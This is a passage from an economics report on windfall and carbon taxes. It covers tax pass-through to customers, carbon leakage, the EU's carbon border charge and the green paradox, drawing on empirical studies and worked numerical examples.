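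A new EU-wide tax faces a legal obstacle because EU tax laws normally need every member state's agreement. The EU avoided this requirement in 2022 by using its emergency powers, and oil companies and others are still challenging that tax in court. On 22 October 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, concluded that the tax was lawful and had not needed unanimity. He relied heavily on the tax being exceptional and temporary, which governments would find harder to say of a second such tax within four years. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

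A legal study in November suggested that the EU could also avoid a veto by designing the levy to serve climate or energy policy instead of raising revenue, according to Euronews' *EU could bypass national vetoes on fossil fuel windfall tax, lawyers say* (2026). A windfall tax doesn't easily fit that description, so it might have to serve climate policy through how governments spent the money.

It is too early to see any effect of the 2026 taxes on investment. Companies are still earning the profits that Poland is taxing, and the EU has no proposal for them to respond to. Even if a company cancelled a new field today, the effect on oil production might not appear until the 2030s.

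## Does passing the cost on to customers weaken a tax?

When companies pass a tax on to their customers, as critics often say they will, this usually doesn't weaken a tax meant to reduce an activity, because higher prices give customers a reason to buy less. Passing the cost on is a bigger problem for a windfall tax, which governments want a company's owners to bear.

### Who sends the money and who bears the cost

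Suppose honey sells for $10 a jar and the government introduces a tax of $1 a jar. If sellers have to send in the money, they might raise the price to $10.67 and keep $9.67. If buyers have to send it in instead, they will offer sellers less, and the price will settle at $9.67. Buyers still spend $10.67 a jar including the tax, and sellers still receive $9.67. How much of the tax each side bears depends on how buyers and sellers respond to prices, not on who is legally required to send in the money.

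Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this principle to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's work in the 1870s and show that it also holds for monopolies. Faivre and Cen list AI developers, companies that deploy AI and data centre owners as groups that could pay an AI tax. By Jenkin's principle, moving the same electricity tax from a data centre's owner to the developer that rents it would mostly change who sends the money to the government, with little effect on who bears the cost.

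### Pass-through and the fall in sales

The supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sellers offer when the price they receive changes by 1%. Write S for the supply elasticity and D for the size of the demand elasticity, ignoring its minus sign. If a tax equal to t% of the price has a pass-through of ρ, buyers pay ρt% more and buy Dρt% less. Sellers receive (1 − ρ)t% less and offer S(1 − ρ)t% less. These two falls must be equal, because every jar sold is also a jar bought. Setting Dρ equal to S(1 − ρ) gives

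ρ = S / (S + D)

fall in quantity = t × S × D / (S + D)

Both formulas assume a competitive market and work best for small taxes. For a 10% tax, they give:

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Pass-through | Rise in price | Fall in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.9% |

Sellers absorb most of a tax when they can't easily change how much they supply, as with land, or perhaps AI chips while the factories are full. For example, if the demand elasticity is 0.5, sellers absorb most of the tax when the supply elasticity is 0.1, but not when it is 1. Because companies pass on little of the tax, buyers pay almost the old price and have little reason to buy less, so the tax does little to reduce sales.

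The critics have a better case when buyers hardly respond to prices. With a demand elasticity of 0.1, sellers pass on 91% of the tax, but sales fall by only 0.9%. Pass-through alone therefore doesn't show how much a tax reduces an activity. Output can fall even when pass-through is close to zero, as it did under the American oil tax of 1980.

### When sellers have market power

A company with no competitors responds differently. Suppose the only ferry to an island would carry 100 passengers a day if it were free, and loses one passenger for every dollar it adds to the fare. Each passenger costs $20 to carry. The most profitable fare is $60, at which the ferry carries 40 passengers and makes a profit of $1,600 a day. A tax of $2 a passenger raises the most profitable fare to $61. The ferry then carries 39 passengers, and its profit falls by $79, slightly more than the $78 it pays in tax. Passengers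 lose about $39.50, nearly all of it in higher fares.

In a competitive market, buyers and sellers share the cost of a small tax between them. A monopoly bears all of it, as Weyl and Fabinger show, and its customers bear an extra cost on top. For markets in between, they use a number θ, which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. The ratio of customers' losses to sellers' losses is

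ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

If sellers pass half of a tax on to customers, customers lose as much as sellers do under perfect competition and half as much under monopoly, as in the ferry example.

If several ferries competed until the fare equalled the cost, the tax would raise the fare from $20 to $22 and cut passengers from 80 to 78. Pass-through would be twice the monopoly's, but passengers would fall by the same 2.5%. Higher pass-through in one market than in another is therefore poor evidence that the tax works better there.

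Pass-through can also exceed 100%. If the ferry's demand elasticity were 2 at every fare, its most profitable fare would be twice its cost, so a $1 tax would raise the fare by $2. The same can happen when a few companies compete. They would all earn more if they all charged more, but the first to raise its price would lose customers. A tax that raises all their costs pushes them to raise prices together.

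### Free permits in Spain

Spanish electricity companies passed on most of the carbon price even though they had received their permits for free. Fabra and Reguant studied the offers that power stations made in Spain's wholesale market from 2004 to 2006 (*Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, 2014). A €1 rise in emissions costs raised the wholesale price by more than 80 cents on average, and by nearly €1 at peak times, according to *A Market Design Proposal for Decoupling Carbon and Electricity Prices* (Finster, Kasberger and Rütten, 2026). Companies passed on most of the cost because customers barely reduce their electricity use in the short run, most competitors' costs rose at the same time, and they could easily change their offers in the daily auction.

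A free permit still costs something to use, because the company could have sold it. Suppose permits trade at €20 and a gas plant needs 0.36 of a permit to generate a megawatt-hour. If the plant stays idle, the company can sell that fraction for about €7. So it will run the plant only if the electricity price covers the fuel plus €7, just as if it had bought the permit. When this plant sets the market price, customers pay the extra €7 and the company keeps it.

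*Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from the Spanish university UC3M, puts the companies' windfall at 80% of the emissions costs. The free permits therefore transferred money from customers to shareholders. If the government had sold the permits instead, electricity prices would have been about the same and the public would have received the money.

Companies that don't burn fossil fuels gain too. With permits at about €80, their price in 2025, and gas at €30 a megawatt-hour, Finster and colleagues calculate that a gas plant's running costs are about €84 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, including about €29 for carbon. When gas sets the price, a wind farm also earns the extra €29 but pays nothing for carbon. That encourages companies to build wind farms, which is part of how a carbon price is supposed to work.

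But higher electricity prices also discourage people from replacing a petrol car or a gas boiler with an electric one. In this respect, pass-through weakens a carbon price, especially where petrol and heating gas are exempt from it. Finster and colleagues propose paying low-carbon generators about €28 less per megawatt-hour whenever the wholesale price is above €100, and giving the money to consumers. They estimate that this would have cut spending on electricity in 2025 by about 8.5% in Austria and 4.7% in Germany. The lower payments would also make new wind farms less profitable.

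In February 2026, Italy issued a decree to reimburse gas plants for their carbon permits so that the cost would not reach consumers, according to Energy Connects' *Italy to Strip Carbon Costs From Power Bills, Jolts Markets*. This would have lowered electricity prices, but it would also have removed much of the gas plants' reason to emit less. Finster and colleagues point out that it would also have favoured polluting generators over clean ones. The law firm Ashurst says the plan will not come into force because the European Commission has set conditions incompatible with it.

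### American manufacturers

Economists who model how carbon taxes affect households commonly assume that companies pass on the whole cost, according to the review *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026). Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker tested this assumption in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (2020), using census data from 1972 to 1997 on American factories in six industries with fairly uniform products. They had no carbon tax to study, so they used changes in fuel prices, though they note that companies and customers may share the cost of a tax differently from the cost of a fuel price rise. When coal became more expensive, for example, electricity prices rose most in states that burned a lot of it, raising costs for factories there.

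On average, a $1 rise in a factory's costs raised its prices by about 70 cents. A different comparison, based on the mix of fuels each industry used, gave about 59 cents. The averages hide large differences between industries:

| Industry | Pass-through of higher costs | Customers' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard boxes | 144% | 63% |
| Bread | 68% | 43% |
| Cement | 181% | 46% |
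| Concrete | 78% | 58% |
| Petrol refining | 32% | 31% |
| Plywood | 107% | 64% |

Cement makers raised prices by more than their costs rose but still bore over half of the loss, because the higher prices reduced their profitable sales. Suppose they sell 1,000 tonnes at $23 a tonne that cost $10 a tonne to make, which is about the markup in the study. If their costs rise by 10 cents a tonne, they raise the price by 18 cents and, at the estimated demand elasticity of 2.9, sell about 23 fewer tonnes. They gain about $80 from the higher margin but lose $13 of profit on each of those 23 tonnes, or about $300. Overall, they lose about $220, while their customers lose about $180.

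Either the markup or the elasticity estimated for cement is probably wrong, because even a monopoly facing that elasticity would charge only about $15 for something that cost $10. The estimates for bread and petrol are also weak, because fuel prices were a poor predictor of those factories' costs. It is safer to conclude that factory owners bore a good part of the cost than to rely on the figure for any one industry.

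For most of these products, passing the cost on to customers would make little difference to how well a carbon tax worked. Energy made up only about 2% of costs in four of the six industries. A tax that raised energy bills by half would therefore add about 1% to costs and no more than about 1% to prices, which few customers would notice. Most of any cut in emissions would have to come from the factories changing how they used energy, as it did among French manufacturers.

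### Taxes on profit

A tax on true profit doesn't change which level of output is most profitable, so in the short run it should barely affect prices, even if the company is a monopoly. Under a 40% profit tax, the ferry would still earn the most by charging $60.

Yet ordinary company taxes do seem to raise prices. *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices* (Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt, 2025) examines 1,058 changes in German municipalities' profit taxes between 2013 and 2017, which affected 4,754 makers of food and personal care products. It uses prices in other parts of Germany, which conditions in the maker's home town were unlikely to have influenced. Within a year, a tax rise of one percentage point raised prices by 0.3% on average, and by more for products with a large market share.

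Baker, Sun and Yannelis used a similar approach in the United States in *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* (2020) and estimated that customers bear about half the cost of company taxes. In a 2023 version of the paper, Baker and colleagues say only that the share may be more than 40%.

One likely reason is that companies can't deduct the return their shareholders require. Suppose a product costs €60 in wages and materials and must earn shareholders €8 after tax. At a tax rate of 30%, the company needs €11.43 of profit before tax, and at 31% it needs €11.59. The extra 16 cents is about 0.2% of the price. This effect should appear slowly, as companies invest less and supply shrinks, because a company can't recover the cost of machines it already owns by producing less. The German prices rose faster, which suggests that investment is not the whole explanation.

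These studies are an imperfect guide to windfall taxes, because they cover lasting changes in ordinary taxes. A one-off tax on profits a company has already earned gives it no reason to raise prices, unless investors expect another such tax and invest less.

But many taxes that governments call windfall taxes do not fall on profit. Enache, an economist at the Tax Foundation, an American research group, says that taxes on electricity sold above a set price, or on an energy company's total sales as in Spain, are more like excise taxes. Spain's current bank tax takes 1 to 7% of net income from interest and fees, according to the Tax Foundation. So each profitable loan adds to a bank's tax bill, whatever its other costs, and the bank can try to recover the money by charging borrowers more.

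A company can also respond by changing the market price. Under the EU's 2022 cap on power stations' revenue, a large company could hold back some of its cheap capacity so that more expensive plants had to run, which raised the price for its other stations. A lone wind farm had no reason to generate less. Nicolay, Spix and Steinbrenner (2026), in *Excess Profit Taxes in Times of Crisis*, found that generators under the cap used less of their capacity in countries that took 90% of the revenue above it than in countries that took 100%. That fits their explanation that companies held back capacity to raise the price, because companies gain more from a higher price if they keep a tenth of the revenue above the cap than if they keep none. But this compares two versions of the cap, so it is weak evidence that companies generated less than they would have with no cap.

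Several countries banned companies from passing the EU's solidarity contribution on to customers, according to *Taxing fossil fuel profits, not consumers*, a report by the campaign groups T&E and CAN Europe. The groups acknowledge that companies raise prices for many reasons, so a regulator enforcing such a ban would have to estimate what the price would have been without the tax.

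## Do taxed activities move somewhere else?

Companies have a harder time passing a tax on to customers when foreign competitors don't pay it. Customers can switch to those competitors, and the taxed activity may move abroad instead of shrinking. Studies of the EU's emissions trading system have found little sign of such moves, while a study of the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, found a clear shift in trade. These results all come from years when carbon prices were low.

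### The leakage rate

Economists measure leakage by dividing the rise in emissions that a policy causes abroad by the fall it causes at home. Suppose a carbon tax leads a country's steel mills to cut emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year. They cut 60,000 tonnes by running cleaner furnaces and 40,000 by making 20,000 fewer tonnes of steel. Foreign mills make 15,000 tonnes of that steel instead, and emit 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel because their furnaces are dirtier. Their emissions rise by 36,000 tonnes, so the leakage rate is 36%, and world emissions fall by 64,000 tonnes.

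Three-quarters of the lost steel production moved abroad in this example. The leakage rate is much lower because most of the emissions cut came from cleaner production, which gives foreign mills no extra sales. If the taxed mills had made the whole cut by producing less, and foreign mills had replaced every tonne, the rate would have been 120% and the tax would have raised world emissions. For a government that wants less steel made, rather than cleaner steel, the 75% matters more than the leakage rate.

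### Sales, investment and fuel prices

Emissions can move quickly if foreign plants have spare capacity and take sales from plants that pay the tax. Investment moves more slowly. A company may keep running its old mill at home but build the next one abroad, so the effect can take a decade or more to appear. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, call the first operational leakage and the second investment leakage.

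Emissions can also rise abroad without production moving there. When a large group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day, and countries that use 40 million of them introduce a carbon tax that would cut their use by 4 million if the oil price stayed the same. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 0.3, the price falls by about 7%. The taxing countries then use about 3.3 million fewer barrels and the others about 1.2 million more, a leakage rate of more than a third. If oil producers pumped the same amount at any price, the rate would be 100%.

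Leakage can even be negative. A carbon price may lead a company to develop a cleaner process for its European plants and then install it elsewhere. The carbon price may also raise the cost of a product that the company makes partly in Europe and partly abroad, so that it sells less and emits less in both places.

### Forecasts

Much of the early work on leakage used computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, production and trade adjust across whole economies. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) cites forecasts of leakage rates under the Kyoto Protocol that mostly range from 5 to 40%, with one as high as 130%. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' survey of such models also includes negative rates. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how readily buyers replace domestic steel with foreign steel, so the forecasts are a poor substitute for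 measurement.

### Trade under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for 37 industrialised countries and the EU, but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. Aichele and Felbermayr used this split to test whether carbon-intensive production had moved. They calculated the carbon content of trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007, counting suppliers' emissions as well as the exporter's own. For an imported machine, that would include emissions from making its steel and generating the electricity.

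They then compared how trade changed between pairs of countries, depending on which of the two had a Kyoto commitment. Their method accounts for changes within each country from year to year, such as growing public support for climate policy, that might have affected both its trade and its decision to commit.

Committed countries' imports from uncommitted ones contained about 8% more carbon than they would have without the commitments. Carbon per unit of goods was about 3% higher, so most of the rise came from importing more goods. The evidence was robust in at least five industries, including basic metals and paper, but textiles and wood products seemed unaffected.

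The 8% is a rise in imported carbon, not a leakage rate. If a country imports goods containing 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from uncommitted countries, an 8% rise adds 1.6 million tonnes. That would be a leakage rate of 32% if the country had cut its own emissions by 5 million tonnes, or 16% if it had cut them by 10 million. Lost exports would add to the leakage, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that later work by the same pair found a 14% fall in committed countries' exports.

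Slides by Felbermayr (2018) report that Kyoto reduced countries' domestic emissions but had no effect on their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it is made. Taken literally, that means trade offset the entire domestic cut. But footprints are hard to measure, and the data may be too noisy to reveal a modest fall.

Another reason for caution is that China's exports grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified Kyoto. The method removes some of that growth from the estimate, but perhaps not all.

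### Trade under the EU system

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested the effect of a carbon price more directly and found no evidence of leakage. They combined administrative records from the EU's emissions trading system with international trade data and used four measures of how strict the policy was. They looked for effects on the value and carbon content of trade, both with individual partners and on net.

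Carbon costs varied widely between industries, so a uniformly small cost does not explain this result. Naegele and Zaklan's earlier paper, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, used different data and put the cost of the carbon in a product at anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of its price. Its preliminary results showed no link between that cost and changes in imports.

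The two pairs of researchers probably disagree because they studied different things. A Kyoto commitment stands for all of a country's climate policies, along with anything else that changed in committed countries at about the same time. Naegele and Zaklan isolated the cost of EU permits, many of which manufacturers received free, so their study is a better guide to what a modest carbon price does by itself. The Kyoto study suggests that a broader set of policies can move some production, but it can't show which one did.

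### Multinational companies

A company with factories on several continents can shift production without building anything, so it should be among the first to respond. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 1,122 such companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 with plants in the EU system. They used data from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects companies' emissions figures by region.

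Researchers measured the share of each company's emissions that came from Europe. Suppose a company emits 60,000 tonnes in Europe and 40,000 elsewhere, a European share of 60%. If it moves 6,000 tonnes abroad, the share drops to 54%. If it eliminates those 6,000 tonnes and changes nothing elsewhere, the share still drops, to about 57%. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of leakage (emissions moving abroad), but a steady share is good evidence against it.

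The researchers found no shift away from Europe among regulated companies compared with unregulated ones, and they ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies seem to have cut emissions outside Europe too. The result also held for companies that the European Commission considered most at risk because they used a lot of energy or faced strong foreign competition.

The 14% limit applies only to shifts within a company. If a European steelmaker loses sales to an unrelated Turkish one, the Turkish company's extra emissions don't appear in the estimate. The data also start two years after the trading system did, though permits were so cheap in those years that companies had little reason to move.

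Studies of foreign investment summarised by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues do find some movement. The EU system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries among Italian companies and increased production in foreign subsidiaries by more, especially in industries that trade a lot. It also encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad, but mainly a small group with relatively little capital in plant and machinery. Neither study measured emissions, and companies also invest abroad to reach new customers, so the extra investment may have caused little leakage.

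### Did low prices and free permits prevent leakage?

Permits cost only €8 to €15 for most of 2008–12, and the EU gave many of them free to industries exposed to foreign competition. Those years are therefore weak evidence that a high carbon price without free permits would not shift emissions to other countries.

The EU's rules link free permits to production. A plant that closes stops receiving them, and since 2021 a large change in a plant's output has changed the number it receives. If the number were fixed, free permits wouldn't protect against lost sales, because a company could still gain by producing less and selling the spare permits.

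Free permits tied to output limit leakage by protecting production at home. Suppose a cement plant emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and receives free permits for 0.7 tonnes. At €80 a permit, its carbon cost is €8 per tonne of cement instead of €64, so it can compete with foreign plants. It can still save that €8 by cutting its emissions to 0.7 tonnes. But its customers see only a small price rise, so they have little reason to use less cement.

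The studies can't show how much difference the free permits made. The industries most exposed to foreign competition also received the most generous allocations, so they might have stayed in Europe because of the permits, or they might have stayed without them. A survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, also cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that firms in the system were more likely than others to say that future carbon pricing might lead them to shrink their European operations by up to 10%. Such answers are weak evidence because managers know that warning of job losses may win them more free permits.

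Some activities move even at very low carbon prices, so low prices alone can't explain the lack of leakage. The north-eastern American states began importing more electricity at a permit price of about $3 a tonne. Power lines already connected them to states outside their trading scheme, and their own power stations had to buy most of their permits. To move production, a European manufacturer would usually have to find new capacity abroad and ship the goods back.

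The effects of a higher carbon price are also hard to predict from those of a lower one. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' model, a low price causes a little leakage, a higher one encourages companies to develop cleaner technology that they also use abroad, and a still higher one causes production to move abroad. The evidence from 2007–14 may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of today's price of around €80. *Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* warned in 2020 that free permits might not give enough protection as prices rose.

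### The EU's border charge

The EU plans to replace free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The charge has applied since January 2026. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). It is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European producers on goods they sell in the EU.

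An importer first works out the emissions from making the goods. It can use the foreign plant's actual figures if an independent verifier has checked them. Otherwise it must use a default value for that product and country, which includes a mark-up to encourage companies to measure their actual emissions, according to *CBAM certificates and price*, a Luxembourg government guide (environnement.public.lu).

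The importer then buys one certificate for each tonne of emissions, less two deductions. The first matches the free permits that European producers still receive. The second credits any carbon price paid abroad, so that the same tonne isn't charged twice. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that this credit covers only what the producer effectively paid, after subtracting free permits, refunds and other compensation. The EU recognises carbon-pricing schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Britain, among others.

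The price of a CBAM certificate follows the average price at EU permit auctions. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 in the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

The table gives a simplified example for 1,000 tonnes of steel. The foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and has paid €10 a tonne for its emissions at home, or €20,000 in all. European mills receive 1.4 free permits per tonne of steel, and a certificate costs €80:

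| | With free permits in the EU | After free permits end |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel | 2,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes |
| Deduction for EU free permits | 1,400 | 0 |
| Credit for the carbon price paid abroad | 250 | 250 |
| Certificates needed | 350 | 1,750 |
| Cost | €28,000 | €140,000 |

The charge will therefore stay fairly small until most of the free permits are gone. The current schedule ends them for these goods in 2034, but the EU may phase them out more slowly. In *EU ETS amendments*, a paper for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder (2026) says that proposals from the Commission in July and from a leading member of the European Parliament in September would both increase free permits.

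Importers have not yet bought any certificates under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that sales begin on 1 February 2027 and that importers have until 30 September to pay the charge on their 2026 imports. Any change in trade so far would reflect what companies expect to owe and the work of measuring emissions. Simulations such as *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) estimate how the charge might affect leakage, but they can't show its actual effect.

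### Gaps in the border charge

Charging for steel but not for things made from it gives companies a reason to import the finished product instead. On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 products, mostly industrial goods with a high steel or aluminium content, to the carbon border adjustment mechanism from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three criteria: carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports must make up at least 10% of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes. The change would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion a year to €265 billion. Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026) reports that the deal also includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes. The Parliament and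 the member states still have to adopt the deal.

Foreign companies can also reduce their charges by sending their cleanest goods to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that Chinese exporters would pay €1,385 million a year by 2034 if their goods' emissions matched the Chinese average, but €303 million if China sent only its lowest-carbon products. In the second case, the exporters would make a net gain of €147 million, because the end of free permits should raise prices in Europe. China could do this fairly easily with steel, since the flat steel covered by the charge is only 0.8% of its production. If the clean mills would have operated anyway, this reshuffling would reduce the charge without reducing emissions.

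The charge doesn't protect European companies' exports. A German mill selling steel in Egypt pays for its emissions in Germany, while a Turkish competitor owes no EU charge on the same sale. The charge also can't prevent leakage through world fuel prices, because that leakage doesn't depend on what Europe imports.

### Moving profits without moving production

When a government taxes profit, a company may be able to move the profit on paper and leave the factory where it is. Suppose a company makes a €100 million annual profit from a factory in a country with a 25% profit tax. It transfers the factory's patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax, and the factory pays the subsidiary €60 million a year to use them. The company now pays €10 million in the first country and €3 million in the second, so its total tax falls from €25 million to €13 million while the factory's output stays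 the same.

A company can shift profit elsewhere by transferring a patent, because nobody can easily check what the patent is worth. Reported profits can therefore overstate how much real activity a tax has driven away. Profit on crude oil is harder to move this way because oil has a published market price. To reduce its bill under a tax on tonnes of emissions, a company has to change the emissions or where they happen, because the tax doesn't depend on profit.

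The global minimum tax, which many countries have introduced since 2024, reduces the gain from shifting profits. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, that country can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can. In the example, the tax on the subsidiary's €60 million rises from €3 million to €9 million. Shifting the profit still saves the company €6 million, down from €12 million.

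The minimum tax also exempts a small return on a company's payroll and physical assets in each country, which leaves governments some room to attract real factories with low taxes. In January 2026 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that countries collect on profits earned elsewhere, though a low-tax country can still top up the tax on profits earned within its borders. These rules don't address carbon leakage because they set a minimum for taxes on profit, not for carbon prices.

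### What keeps an activity in place

Some activities depend on something that can't move, such as an oil field. Rao found little sign that Californian operators shifted output even between neighbouring wells. But a taxed company can still lose sales if customers buy from a different field, as American refiners did when they imported oil during the windfall tax of the 1980s.

Companies are also slow to move plants they have already paid for. Suppose cement sells for €75 a tonne, and a plant costs €50 a tonne to run and €20 to build. A carbon tax of €10 a tonne of cement raises the running cost to €60, so an existing plant stays open. A new plant would cost €80 a tonne in total, so nobody builds one. A study might find no leakage for the first several years, until the old plants wear out. This may help explain why the German companies that invested abroad were mostly those with less capital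 tied up.

Transport costs protect local producers of heavy, cheap goods from imports. If foreign and local cement cost the same to make, and it costs €30 to bring a tonne of foreign cement to an inland city, local plants can bear a carbon cost of nearly €30 per tonne of cement before imports undercut them. Plants near a port have less protection, and makers of light, expensive products such as computer chips have almost none.

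Some activities have to take place near the customer. Swedish drivers could not easily avoid the carbon tax by driving in another country, and only those near a border could buy petrol abroad. Buses and home heating are also hard to move. A power plant can serve customers as far away as the power lines reach, and a data centre can serve some customers from another continent.

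## Does expecting a tax, or its repeal, change when people act?

A tax can move an activity in time as well as across borders. If a government announces in June that it will tax new cars from January, some people who would have bought a car in the spring will buy one in December instead. Sales rise before the tax and drop after it, so comparing the two periods exaggerates how much the tax reduced car-buying. Expecting a tax can also reduce the taxed activity before the tax begins. A household that expects petrol to become expensive may choose a smaller car now, and so burn less petrol.

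### The green paradox

In *Public policies against global warming*, Sinn (2008) argued that a carbon tax could speed up global warming if fuel owners expected it to rise quickly. An oil owner can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave it in the ground to sell later. A future tax makes waiting less profitable, so owners sell more today. The extra supply lowers today's price, and buyers burn more. Sinn called this the green paradox.

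Suppose competing owners have 100 million barrels that cost nothing to extract, and can sell them now or in ten years. In each period, buyers pay $40 a barrel if owners sell 60 million barrels, and a dollar more for each million fewer. Money invested for ten years grows by 50%. Owners will sell in both periods only if the later price, after tax, is 1.5 times the price now:

P₂ − t₂ = 1.5 × (P₁ − t₁)

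Here P is the price buyers pay and t is the tax per barrel. The result depends on how the tax changes over time:

| Tax per barrel | Sold now | Sold later | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 million | 40 million | $40 | $60 |
| $25, later only | 70 million | 30 million | $30 | $70 |
| $25 in both periods | 55 million | 45 million | $45 | $55 |
| $10 now, $15 later | 60 million | 40 million | $40 | $60 |

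Announcing a future tax raises current sales by 10 million barrels, while imposing the same tax in both periods reduces them by 5 million. A tax per barrel that rises at the interest rate doesn't change when owners sell, because they can't reduce its cost by selling earlier or later. So the tax speeds up extraction only if it rises faster than the interest rate.

Sinn shows that a tax set as a percentage of the price speeds up extraction if the tax rate grows faster than the interest rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. Sinn put that share at about 15% for crude oil in 2006. At an interest rate of 5%, the limit is therefore growth of 0.75% a year, so a tax rate of 20% could rise to only 20.15% the next year without speeding up extraction.

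The example also assumes that owners eventually sell every barrel. Suppose instead that the last 20 million barrels cost $50 each to extract. With the $25 tax in the later period only, owners sell about 67 million barrels now and 25 million later, and leave about 8 million in the ground. Early sales still rise, but total sales fall.

Van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015), in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, distinguish a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise in the short run, from a strong one, in which the total harm from warming also rises. The strong paradox is less likely when the tax leaves a lot of fuel unburned. Neither occurs if the government charges the full cost of the harm from the start.

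### The Acid Rain Program

In November 1990 the United States passed a law to cap sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. The first phase began in January 1995 and covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units, so coal owners had four years to sell more before demand fell. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested whether they did. It used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 and compared the plants in the first phase with other plants in the same states, most of which already faced stricter limits.

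The price of coal bought for immediate delivery was about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for sulphur grew by about 40%. Yet the first-phase plants did not buy more coal overall than the comparison plants. Only first-phase plants that bought more than 40% of their coal without long-term contracts seem to have responded, increasing their purchases by roughly 14 to 17% relative to the other first-phase plants. The first-phase plants also began buying cleaner coal in 1991, the opposite of what the green paradox predicts. Di Maria and colleagues found no substantive evidence that emissions rose.

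The fall in price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study has no comparison group for prices. Prices also moved a lot from year to year, and in 1991, the first full year after the law passed, coal was only about 3% cheaper than in 1989.

The power stations also could do little to respond. Most of their coal came under long-term contracts, many already ran at nearly full output, and four years was too short to justify building more capacity. Di Maria and colleagues warn that countries with fast-growing energy demand and weak climate policies might make more use of cheap fuel.

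### The American climate bill of 2009–10

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) studies the collapse of a climate bill. In April 2010, three senators were about to unveil a plan to cap American carbon emissions from 2013. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican among them, withdrew on a Saturday, two days before the launch, and the other two seem not to have known beforehand. If the expected cap had been holding coal prices down, prices should have risen when the cap became less likely.

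The price of coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery, did rise. A draft of the study, Lemoine (2013), put the increase at $1.30 a short ton. The published version links the response to an increase in coal storage, which makes sense if coal had become more valuable to keep. It estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is only about 0.2% of a year's American emissions from energy, but the bill never passed, so no later cuts offset it.

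The weakness of this design is that it depends on one weekend. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding at the same time. They also note that on a prediction market, where people bet on whether a carbon cap would become law, the odds of passage fell by ten percentage points over that weekend but rose by almost five on the Monday.

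Norman and Schlenker instead compared daily changes in those odds with daily changes in oil futures prices from May 2009 to December 2010. Oil prices tended to fall when the bill became more likely to pass. Their results imply that going from no chance of passage to certainty would have lowered oil prices by 3.4%, or by 7.1% when they used only days with large changes in the odds.

They conclude that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4%. They did not observe that increase, but it matches the price falls multiplied by 0.59, the demand elasticity in their theoretical example. People respond much less to fuel prices in the short run, and an elasticity of 0.1 would give an increase of less than 1%. The evidence that expected climate policy lowers fuel prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads people to burn much more fuel.

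### Temporary and lasting taxes

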